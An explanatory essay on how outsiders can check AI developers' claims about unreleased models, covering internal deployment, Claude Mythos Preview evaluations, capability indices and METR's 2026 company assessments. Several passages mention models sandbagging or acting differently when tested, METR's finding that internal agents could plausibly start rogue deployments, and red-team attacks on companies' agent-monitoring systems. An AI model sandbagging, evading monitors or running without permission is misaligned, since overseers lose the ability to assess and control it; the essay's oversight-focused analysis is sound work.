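# Verifying AI developers' claims about models they have not released

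## What it takes to check a claim about an unreleased model

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their newest models in their own work before anyone else can, and they may never sell some of them. An unreleased model is a trained model, or a snapshot saved partway through training, that the public cannot use. Most of what outsiders know about such a model comes from the company that built it. Verifying the company's claims means checking them against evidence that it does not wholly control. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report on some of the risks of models they use internally, so officials increasingly receive statements about systems they have never seen.

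### From training to release

A developer makes a large language model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and its staff can use any of them.

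Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including building later models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) also counts publicly sold models that do sensitive jobs inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining its infrastructure. The wider definition suits a regulator better, because the version used internally can differ greatly from the version on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies can also let a model read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can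 do.

A developer can have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, would misbehave, and its staff then used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Internal deployment often has no start date, because staff try a model on a few experiments, then give it more permissions, then come to depend on it. Kwon and Casper point out that in that case, a rule requiring an assessment before "deployment" sets no identifiable deadline for the assessment.

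Outsiders can learn more about a model once it is released. Researchers run their own tests, customers find out whether the model does the job they bought it for, competitors compare it with their own models, and journalists report its failures. The price gives some indication of what the model costs to run. This market evidence is valuable because it does not depend on the developer's honesty, and thousands of people can notice if a company exaggerates what its product can do.

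A model that stays inside the company produces no market evidence. Information goes only from the company to outsiders, and mostly when the company chooses. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem for the regulator. Its power to demand documents usually depends on facts such as how much computing power a developer used and what the model can do, but it cannot see those facts until it has used that power.

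Companies have reasons not to release their best models. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do some of their work helps the leading company extend its lead, and selling that model would share the advantage with competitors. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant predicted that companies would hold back a large model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Customers would then learn little about the large model from using the cheaper ones. In 2026, four companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, so it could examine the gap between internal and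 released models directly.

### Four kinds of claim

Companies make four kinds of claim about these models, and evidence that settles one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

To show that its unreleased model is strong, a company may announce that the model has proved a theorem or found a flaw in widely used software. Outsiders can often check the result without access to the model, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. But they cannot tell from the result how many attempts the model needed, what they cost or how much a human helped. Vaguer claims are harder to check. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, separates claims about things that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from claims about abstractions such as intelligence. Evidence that a model solved a problem does not establish that it is "the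 most intelligent model in the world" without further argument.

A company may claim that an unreleased model is not dangerously strong, meaning that its tests found the model below some threshold, for example that it gives no significant help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. To assess this claim, an outsider needs the test protocol, the threshold, the reason for setting it there and the range of what the testers tried. According to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. They call this an "evidential inversion" because the statements that justify releasing a model are the hardest to reproduce, while anyone can rerun a classic image-recognition benchmark, on which little depends. Their example is Mythos Preview.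 Even though Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model, key parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

A company might tell a regulator that it has no model stronger than the one it sells or the one it has declared. This claim covers every chip cluster and every saved model snapshot in the company, so even unlimited access to the declared model would not settle it.

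A company may claim that AI is, or is not, speeding up its research. Governments care about this because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone outside expects. Checking the claim requires comparing the actual pace of research with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody observes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, and a high score may not lead to higher productivity because of the frictions of a real workplace. The paper proposes 14 measures to use together, including how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its chips between uses, the share of its research budget that goes to capital, and how often AI is involved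 in high-stakes decisions.

Nearly all of those figures are in the company's own records. The public has a weaker figure, Anthropic's disclosure that its staff experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Research may not go four times as fast as a result, because people who write code faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A company also has reasons to overstate the gain to investors and understate it to a regulator who might step in.

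### Why a negative claim is harder to check

One checked success can support a claim that a model can do something, but a claim that no model can do something, or that no stronger model exists, requires complete evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this asymmetry for treaties between states. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as the established way to prove that one has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To prove that it lacks the capability, it has to hand over a lot of evidence of different kinds, and the other side may reasonably wonder what it left out. The same asymmetry applies when a company makes claims to a regulator.

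A single success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but repeated failures only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. A model with a true success rate of 3% would do the same about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05), so evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. After 1,000 straight failures they can say it is below about 0.3%, but somebody who ran such a model 10,000 times could still succeed about 30 times. These limits hold only for the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluators tried.

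The claim that no stronger model exists is even harder to check, since there is no model to run the test on. A company can give a convincing account of what one team does, but it has great trouble showing that no other team exists. Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with this problem. They start from declarations, because a list of sites, chips and models is specific enough to be proved wrong. They search separately for omissions and inconsistencies, which also deters people from leaving things out. They also rely on computing power being finite, so the more of it a developer can account for, the less remains for anything hidden.

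The usefulness of that last method depends on how much chip time remains unexplained. A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors match 95% of those hours to declared work, 10.8 million remain unexplained. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, those hours are enough for about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer could still train an undeclared model large enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. This calculation covers only the chips that the inspectors know about.

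### How a claim can be false without a lie

A developer can report its test results honestly and still be wrong about its own model. It cannot tell what the model can do by reading its weights, so it has to run tests, and these can miss things. A strong model will score low if testers put too little effort into drawing out its abilities, which is called elicitation, or give it poor tools. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

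An accurate result also goes out of date. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February while connecting it to new tools. Each change looks minor, but by March the system may be able to do things that the January assessment ruled out. Products for sale change too, but customers want stable versions, so outsiders have something fixed to test.

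Companies can also be mistaken about their safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record can embarrass them later. That seems right for models that are eventually released, but much less so for a model that never is, since the truth about it may never come out. The risk of embarrassment also doesn't prevent honest errors. They also mention that a requirement to publish findings may give a company an incentive not to look too hard for them. A regulator who obtains a company's complete test results can confirm that the company reported them accurately, but that doesn't show the tests were any good. When the claim is that a model is not dangerously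 strong, the quality of the tests is usually what matters.

### How much outsiders can check now

Two studies have tried to measure how many published claims an outsider could verify. One of them, *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It assessed whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it, and scored the claim's reproducibility on a custom six-field rubric. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

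The three main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and no access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation. The claim that "the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure", for example, is ambiguous because nobody can say what result would make it false. Clearer writing would fix the wording, and fuller documentation would fix the protocol descriptions. Neither would give outsiders access to the evaluation context, which they normally lack when a model is unreleased.

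The audit was a proof of concept with a small sample of 61 claims. Even if the claims were drawn at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A claim that failed may still be true, but a reader has no way to tell. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards (the short documents that accompany published models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It used a looser standard, whether the evidence supported the claim, and rated 38.1% of the claims well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no substantiation at all. The audit and Mahule's study measured different things, so their percentages should not be averaged. Both suggest that most published claims fall short even where public documentation exists, and claims about an unreleased model are harder to check.

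### Four questions for any check

The evidence needed to check a claim about an unreleased model may be with the company, an evaluator working under contract, a government or an employee, or in the chips themselves. Whoever has it can usually refuse to share it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a sensible rule for scientific papers: if no outsider may examine the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, authors may mention the claim but may not base a verdict such as "below the threshold" on it. A regulator could adopt the same rule.

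A check can fail if the company shows inspectors the wrong snapshot of the model, the tests are too weak, or the evaluator softens its findings for fear of losing access.

Checking a claim about an unreleased model takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues leave out of their analysis. They give more attention to the risks of disclosure. A description of a company's safeguards can help an attacker get around them, and details of how the company uses its models can reveal its methods to competitors. News that it has moved a large share of its chips to internal research might lead those competitors to do the same.

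## Claims that a withheld model is strong: Claude Mythos Preview and later results

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, attributed the decision to a "striking leap" in hacking ability. The company said the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, with little human guidance. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, so outsiders had no rule to check the decision against and could only ask whether the ability was real.

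Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, allowed only cybersecurity work. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The organisations' use of the model is weak market evidence, since Anthropic chose them and gave them free credits.

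### What the outside testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute described two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

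The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may also have understated the model's ability, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit.

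In May the institute tested a newer snapshot. This snapshot finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the model had failed to complete in the first round, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities since its launch. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), explains instead that Glasswing partners had been using the stronger snapshot since April 7, and that some early tests had used an older one. For several weeks, then, the best-known government results described a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners had. Some sceptics who said that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were right about the snapshot they were discussing.

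METR also tested the early snapshot. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the difficulty of the tasks the model can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human completion time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

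METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is not a guaranteed minimum, since the interval extends well below it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that, in METR's view, the tasks could still distinguish a much stronger model from the best public ones but could not support precise comparisons. METR's test therefore supports the claim that the model was strong but gives little idea of how strong.

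### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability *a*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*. In the usual form of the method, the predicted score is

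1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(a − d)</sup>)

A computer chooses all the values together to match the predictions to the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are nearly useless for ranking strong models. With a steepness of 1, a model exactly at a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%. Models three and four units above score 95% and 98%, a difference small enough for a few faulty questions to hide.

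For its June review, Epoch AI built a cybersecurity version of the index from about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI called the advance in that skill clear.

The review is only partly independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI did its own analysis, but it took several of the Mythos scores from Anthropic's publications, and one of the benchmarks behind the jump, a test on financial contracts that run as software, is Anthropic's own. However, the UK institute's simulations and two outside benchmarks also contributed to the jump, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's numbers alone.

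Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large practical advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. That could reflect a better model or just more searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. The best natural experiment was curl, widely used software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. The partners' count of 10,000 flaws doesn't settle this, because nobody knows what an older model would have found with the same money.

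Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. It uses Epoch AI's method and data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public collection, but adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The scale of such an index depends on the benchmarks and models used to calculate it. Only a few tests and models link Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones, so a given number on the AECI does not mean the same as that number on the ECI. Anthropic acknowledges this, and says a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

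As measured by the AECI, Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company's analysts placed the start of the faster period. Outsiders can use the same method, but they need the private scores to reproduce the calculation.

Anthropic published the AECI only as a chart. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blogger read the values off the chart and used them to predict METR's result. The prediction for Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours, according to the follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. Another post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, extrapolated from the same index and arrived at 87 hours, about twice as long. METR's measurement refutes neither prediction, because METR tested the early snapshot and Anthropic's chart scored the launch version. No existing test could show which prediction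 was closer.

### Results that anyone can check

Sometimes a company can show that a model is strong without giving outsiders access to it. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

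A second example concerns elliptic curves, which underlie much of the encryption used online. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied "seed" numbers for a US standard adopted in 2000 without explaining their origin, and some people suspected a backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator initialized from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). He did not need the model to do this, because anyone who knows the answer can run the generator and check that it produces the seeds.

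Both results establish a minimum for what these systems can do, even for readers who distrust the companies, but they don't show how much more the systems can do. A model that proved one conjecture in three days may be able to prove fifty, or the problem may have happened to suit it.

A company can also publish a success and leave out the failures. A model that succeeds on 0.3% of its attempts at a problem has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries. Leaving out the failures matters a great deal when checking an answer takes an expert a week. It matters less in mathematics, where a computer can easily reject wrong proofs and a low success rate mostly means a larger bill. Valsorda's reproduction confirms where the seeds came from, but the half-hour figure still comes from Anthropic.

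Even Anthropic had trouble working out how much people had contributed to its model's results. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution appeared to be real but smaller than it first looked, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic could check the whole timeline of the work, which is not available to someone who has only the finished proof.

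Some results are also much easier to check than others. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two weaknesses its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that an attack of this kind runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers can share their code for anyone to run. The other result, a modest speed-up in attacking a reduced form of the AES cipher, is harder to confirm. A Lean proof can help, but it guarantees only the theorem as written, and an expert still has to judge whether that theorem matches the announced result.

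### The December statement on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI made a much more consequential claim without giving outsiders any evidence to check. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

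Governments had already confirmed part of this. On December 2 the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The companies' statement then linked the NSA's announcement to their own findings.

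Relevant experts with no AI model to sell vouched for the finding under their own names, which makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood it. But Whitehouse vouched only for the discovery, not for an AI's part in it. The companies also do not say how much of the work the models did, and credit researchers who were testing them. The confirmed finding is therefore weaker evidence of an unreleased model's strength than the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, although it may matter far more to everyone's security.

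The two governments' confirmations may also not be independent. The British agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and if it relied on the American analysis, its confirmation adds little. Both agencies were already pressing organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". This is a reason for some caution about how urgent officials make the discovery sound, though not for doubting the mathematics.

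How companies and governments responded helps somewhat in judging the severity. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move, but Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030. The US agencies' joint statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat", and Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, read this as a disagreement between the government and its own NSA. The two messages may instead have been meant for different audiences, and nobody without the details can tell which explanation is right.

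The companies could have offered slightly more by publishing cryptographic hashes of their technical reports, but their statement contains none. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it would not have helped an attacker because it reveals nothing useful about a long report's contents. The companies could later have released the reports and used the hashes to prove exactly what they knew in December.

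### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many people suspected it was advertising. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who suspected the claims were "overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model and the role of humans was unclear. Anthropic did have a motive to advertise. By September both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. Announcing that a model is too powerful to sell helps with both.

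Appearing strong also has disadvantages for a developer. The US placed export controls on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and customers temporarily lost access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company apologised for the disruption and later restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved it. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to describe its next model modestly, at least to officials.

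The Mythos Preview report contains a claim of each sort. Anthropic claimed a leap in hacking, but it also concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, which it defines as compressing two years of progress into one. The main evidence was the company's experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind its recent advances, who said AI had not helped them much. It called this its most direct evidence that AI had not caused the speed-up, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, and gave outside reviewers more detail. One group of outside testers found that the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group regarded four as a minimum because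 the model had little time.

The hacking claim got much more scrutiny, and exaggeration about a specific, advertised skill is fairly easy to catch. The UK institute could have found nothing unusual, and curl's maintainers did find little unusual. Outsiders are less likely to look for an ability that a company has played down. A regulator with limited staff would do better to leave claims of strength largely to outside testers and spend its time on claims that a model falls short of a threshold, starting with the internal records that show whether people or AI made each advance.

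## METR's 2026 assessments inside AI companies

The internal records that could settle such questions belong to the companies, and in 2026 some companies let METR read part of them. METR ran two large assessments. In the first, in February and March, it examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. In the second, at Anthropic between August and October, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. The companies took part voluntarily and could redact non-public information from what METR published.

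### The pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results of the first assessment, which METR treated as a pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. An evaluator who reads this text may notice that the model has recognised a test or is underperforming on purpose. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

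METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report within those limits. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

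METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop. It assessed each company as a whole instead of a particular model, and designed the process to be repeated regularly. This suits internal deployment because a review tied to product launches would miss models that are never released.

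Under some earlier arrangements, companies had to approve METR's evaluation reports before publication. In the pilot, none of the four companies could veto the public report, but until a company approved the disclosure of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR wrote the private reports before that point, so a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw.

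Allowing companies to leave without public notice biases the published results because those with the worst results have the most reason to leave. Suppose ten companies join a future round and three of them have serious problems. If two of those three read their private reports and leave, the public report covers eight companies, only one with serious problems. Readers see a rate of 12.5% instead of 30%, and they can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. The pilot's report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

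The possibility that a company will withdraw can also affect an evaluator even if none does. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons matters more to a regulator with few inspectors, which would want to know which company to visit first.

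In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It said the companies had removed nothing else important to those conclusions. Some supporting details were removed without being mentioned.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave silently in a first attempt, because the process had no established template and some companies might have refused to join otherwise. Publishing the number of companies that start each round would be a partial remedy, since readers would know if any had left, although in such a small industry they might also guess which.

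METR has also checked companies' safeguards on shorter visits. After the attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. On October 22, METR published the results, which included several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this and would need another visit to do so.

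### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second assessment examined a claim about the pace of research, which is harder to test. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The work ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

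That comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work, which is very little compared with either organisation's budget. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it got free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. For Anthropic, the main burdens were probably the time its researchers spent explaining their data and the risk of letting outsiders see it.

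Accounts differ on whether METR could use Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked unrestricted access to them, which could mean that it had some. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR neither requested nor received access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own description of what Anthropic provided, which supports Brinsa's account. The description lists benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews, but not use of the models.

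Two other arrangements may have caused the confusion. METR did test internal models in the pilot, and on October 15, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

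METR did not have the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks on them. It could redo the analysis and check whether Anthropic's scores were consistent with the company's other records and with what staff said in interviews. But METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had run a test badly or left an inconvenient score out of the data. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that METR received more information than it had expected.

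### How much faster the models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on November 5, 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can clearly tell whether an answer is right. The team said that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

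The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices analysts make before they fit a trend. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

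The result is a ratio, so it also depends on the pace of progress in the earlier period. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 12 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only about 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

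When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the 1.9 less and the second a reason to trust it more, and the public data are not enough to choose between them.

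Many of the benchmarks have also become too easy to distinguish well between Anthropic's best models. Even a perfect measurement would not show how far the progress extends to work that is hard to grade, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

The public evidence therefore makes some acceleration likely but leaves its size very uncertain. METR was somewhat more confident because it also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version. Readers cannot see that evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust it.

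### What the internal models added

Anthropic's scores for unreleased models let METR measure the gap between the progress inside a company and the progress visible in its products, which outsiders normally cannot do. METR needed a date for each model to put it on the timeline. For a model with no release date, the useful date is the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one such model, an internal "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release.

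The measured pace of progress can depend on whether models are dated by when staff get them or by when they are released. If a company always waited three months between giving a model to its staff and selling it, release dates would show the right pace, only three months late. If the wait grows, release dates make progress look slower than it is. For example, if staff receive three models in January, April and July, each 5 points better than the one before, the index inside the company rises by 10 points in six months. If customers get the same models in February, June and October, the same rise takes eight months, a pace 25% slower.

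At Anthropic, adding the newest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9 times. That change is modest compared with the other uncertainties. The internal models had more effect on the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. The later internal models make that argument harder to defend, because their scores kept rising at the faster pace. A regulator would respond differently to a single jump than to a lasting change of pace, and the evidence that favoured a lasting change came from models the public could not use.

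### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on AI's share.

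The 80% applies only to the increase in speed, so AI's contribution also depends on the size of that increase. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the rate is only 1.3 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and if it is 3 times, to 2.6 times. Both the 80% and the total acceleration are uncertain, so AI's contribution could be anywhere from modest to very large.

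The interviews help explain why AI's share of the acceleration is hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that colleagues had often left ideas untested if coding them would take a day or two, but now tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Both could be right about their own part of the company. To separate the two effects, METR would have needed to know how fast Anthropic would have moved with the new staff but without the AI.

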